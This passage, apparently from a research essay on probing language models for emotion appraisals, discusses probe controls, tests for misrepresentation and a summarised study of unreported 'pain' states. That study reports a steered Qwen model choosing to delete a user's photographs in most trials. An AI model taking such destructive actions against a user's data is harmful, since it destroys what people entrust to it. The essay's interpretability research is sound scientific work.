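- Misrepresentation: the activation can be wrong about an input, and correcting it then makes the output better.

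The interventions must leave the activation otherwise unchanged, which Harding checks with probes for other properties. Real interventions only approximate this, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree.

A held-out R² above that of suitable baselines would meet the information condition for an appraisal. To test the use condition, researchers could move each event's predicted pleasantness towards the average, check that probes for the emotions and the other appraisals still give nearly the same predictions, and measure how often the model still names the right emotion. Tak and colleagues' steering doesn't test the use condition because it adds a signal instead of reducing one.

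Harding requires the reduction to hold for every plausible way later layers could extract the information. In practice, researchers can fit several probes and check each one. Harding also measures information by how uncertain a probe's prediction is, so a classifier that assigns a probability to each of the five ratings would fit the definition better than a regression probe, which outputs a single number.

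The check on other properties may fail for pleasantness. The emotion labels explain most of the variance in pleasantness ratings, so an intervention that changes pleasantness will tend to change the predicted emotion too. Harding accepts that in such cases it may be indeterminate which of two correlated properties the model represents. If so, there would be no fact about whether the activation represents pleasantness or joy, and collecting more texts from the same kind of source would not change that.

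### A test for misrepresentation

When a probe's prediction is wrong, the error could come from the probe or from the model. Suppose the writer and all five readers rated 100 events as predictable, and a predictability probe gives about 4 for 70 of them and about 2 for the other 30. The 30 low predictions could be probe errors, or the model itself could represent those events as unpredictable.

If the model misjudged the 30 events with low predictions, it should treat them as unexpected, for example by answering "surprise" more often. Suppose it answers "surprise" for 18 of these 30 events and for 7 of the other 70. Both groups have the same true ratings, so the output follows the probe's prediction instead of the true rating. If the low predictions were only random errors of the probe, the two proportions should be similar.

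A word such as "suddenly" could still have affected the probe and the answer separately. To check for this with Harding's intervention, we raise the 30 activations until the probe predicts 4, keep the other probes' predictions fixed, and let the model continue. If it then names the right emotion more often, the low values probably contributed to its errors. Random changes of the same size should not help, and neither should raising the 70 activations that were already about right.

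Tak and colleagues' filter removes the texts that the model mislabelled, which are the ones this test needs most. The test also requires correct ratings to compare against, but writers and readers can disagree about an event, as they did about the funeral. Using only events that both rated similarly avoids this problem.

Philosophers disagree on whether the possibility of error is necessary for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that in Fred Dretske's theory, a state can carry the information that something is true only if it is true, so carrying information can't by itself account for mistakes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has an information condition nearly identical to Harding's and a closely related condition on use, but it omits misrepresentation. It argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's success or failure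 on its own, so a test for representation doesn't need to include error. Even on this view, errors are valuable evidence about appraisals, because when the model judges an event correctly, its judgement matches the true rating and we can't tell which of the two the probe is following.

### Why a low R² does not show absence

A low R² has several possible explanations besides missing information.

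The activation may encode the rating non-linearly, as the early layers of Llama 3.2 1B seem to encode emotion labels. A non-linear appraisal probe would be worth trying, with controls for what the probe can learn by itself.

The information may also be at another token. In "The factory closed, although my manager had ruled it out", the evidence about predictability comes in the last few words. Activations at those words could encode predictability without the model moving that information to the end of the prompt, where the model only has to name an emotion. Probes at other tokens could detect it.

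Noisy ratings also lower R², even if the model's judgement is good, so human readers' accuracy is a better standard than a perfect score.

Asking the model directly to rate predictability in words also helps. If its ratings are accurate, its activations must contain the information somewhere while it answers, but they may not contain it when the model is asked only for an emotion.

### Whose appraisal it is

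"The model represents pleasantness" could mean that it represents how pleasant the writer found an event, that it is preparing to output "joy", or that it evaluates something as pleasant for itself. More than one of these could produce the same probe R².

We can test whether a probe tracks a particular person's appraisal by keeping the event the same and changing which person we ask about. For example, we could follow "I beat my sister at chess" with a question about what the writer felt in one prompt and what the sister felt in another. A probe that tracks each person's appraisal should predict high pleasantness for the writer and low pleasantness for the sister. If it predicts high pleasantness for both, it may be detecting the writer's point of view or the general tone of the sentence.

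This example also changes the correct emotion word, so it needs a second control. Half the prompts could use "A" as the answer for joy and "B" for sadness, and the other half could reverse the letters. If the probe's prediction stays the same when the letters change, it isn't simply detecting the next word. It could still be detecting the concept of joy, so the comparison within each emotion remains necessary.

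Neither test shows that the model appraises anything itself. In appraisal theory, people evaluate what an event means for them. An event in a stranger's life has no obvious consequence for Llama 3.2 1B, and the crowd-enVENT ratings describe the writers' reactions, so a probe fitted to those ratings can show at most what the model has inferred about the writers. Gilg and colleagues came closer to a model's own evaluations by using its choices between tasks as probe targets, but a preference between tasks doesn't show that the model has feelings about them.

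### A state that models do not report

*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that a model's own reports, which could be used to check a probe, can disagree with it. Ferrara used a pain direction, found by Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of fear, sadness and other controls. Ferrara added this direction to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 while they read and answered a neutral task, then asked them what had changed. Some versions of the models had extra training to stop them from routinely denying feelings.

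Ferrara compared these reports with those from trials with no added direction and trials with random directions that disrupted the output equally. As a further control, Ferrara showed the model its own altered answer without adding the direction, because a self-critical answer could reveal the state without any access to the activations.

In 35 of 36 combinations of model version, question and strength, the smaller models' reports never named the injected pain. In the remaining combination, Llama's reports named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 with the altered text alone. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's reports never named it in 2,880 trials, half of them with the extra training. Yet linear probes at the position where the report began distinguished pain from sadness with 98% to 100% balanced accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% from the altered text alone.

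At about the strength used in the original study, keeping the direction active during the question made little difference, and models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else, so the steering seems to have affected any judgement about emotion. However, in 6 of 20 comparisons, models named injected sadness or fear more often in reports about themselves than in judgements of the passage.

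The pain direction also affected the models' choices. The larger Qwen model, without the extra training, had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp. It deleted the photographs in 80.2% of trials with the pain direction added, 29.2% with the sadness direction and 0% with no direction added. The state was therefore detectable and influenced behaviour, but the model didn't report it.

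After Ferrara trained small sets of additional weights on 80 tasks, the models named the injected state correctly on all 40 new tasks in every version tested. But this ability hardly extended to new states. A Qwen model trained on six directions named five others correctly in 0% to 6% of trials under the trained question, and called sadness "pain" every time. Ferrara notes that the training may have created a way of reporting the state that the original model lacked.

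The near-perfect probe scores are not a benchmark for appraisal probes, because Ferrara added the same vector in every trial of a given condition and strength. That is much easier to detect than natural differences in pleasantness between thousands of events. In the main experiment, Ferrara added nothing at the report position, so attention still had to carry the signal there. As Ferrara acknowledges, the probes show that the signal was detectable at that position but not that the model used it there.

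For appraisals, the study suggests that a model may use what it represents in one task but not in another. A model could use predictability to choose between "surprise" and "sadness" but give a poor rating when asked how predictable the event was. The probe could then be right even though the model's stated rating was wrong, so a high R² would not show that the model could state the rating. This failure to report may not extend to questions about other people, because Ferrara asked models about their own states, and GPT-4 rated writers' appraisals about as well as human readers did.

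Ferrara also tested whose pain the direction tracks. Relative to their controls, first-person sentences about pain moved activations about twice as far along it as matched third-person sentences. But the directions built from the two kinds of sentence were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.63 to 0.73. Ferrara then compared insults and threats aimed at the assistant with the same words aimed at a coworker or the user. The response was clearly strongest for the assistant in only 3 of 32 layers in Llama, 6 of 28 in the smaller Qwen model and 15 of 64 in the larger one. The label "pain" therefore doesn't establish whose pain a direction tracks, and the same caution applies to "pleasantness".

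### Matching evidence to claims

Each claim in the table assumes that the experiment used held-out texts and suitable controls.

| Evidence | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| R² is higher than with shuffled ratings | The activation contains linearly usable information about the appraisal or something correlated with it |
| R² rises from one layer to the next | The model's processing has made that information easier to extract linearly at this token |
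| The probe predicts differences that emotion scores and other appraisals do not explain | The activation contains information more specific to this appraisal |
| R² is low | This kind of probe, with this much data, does not recover these ratings from this activation |
| Adding the appraisal vector changes the answer more than control vectors do | The direction can influence the model's output |
| Reducing the appraisal information, with other properties held fixed, makes the answers worse | The model uses the information for this task |
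| The model's errors follow the probe, and correcting the activation reduces them | Together with evidence of information and use, the activation represents the appraisal in Harding's sense and sometimes misrepresents it |
| The prediction changes with the person in question but not with the required answer word | The activation tracks something about that person's reaction, not just the next word |
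| The model states the appraisal accurately when asked | The information is available for a verbal answer to that question |
| The model does not report a state that a probe detects | The state does not reach the model's reports under the questions tested |
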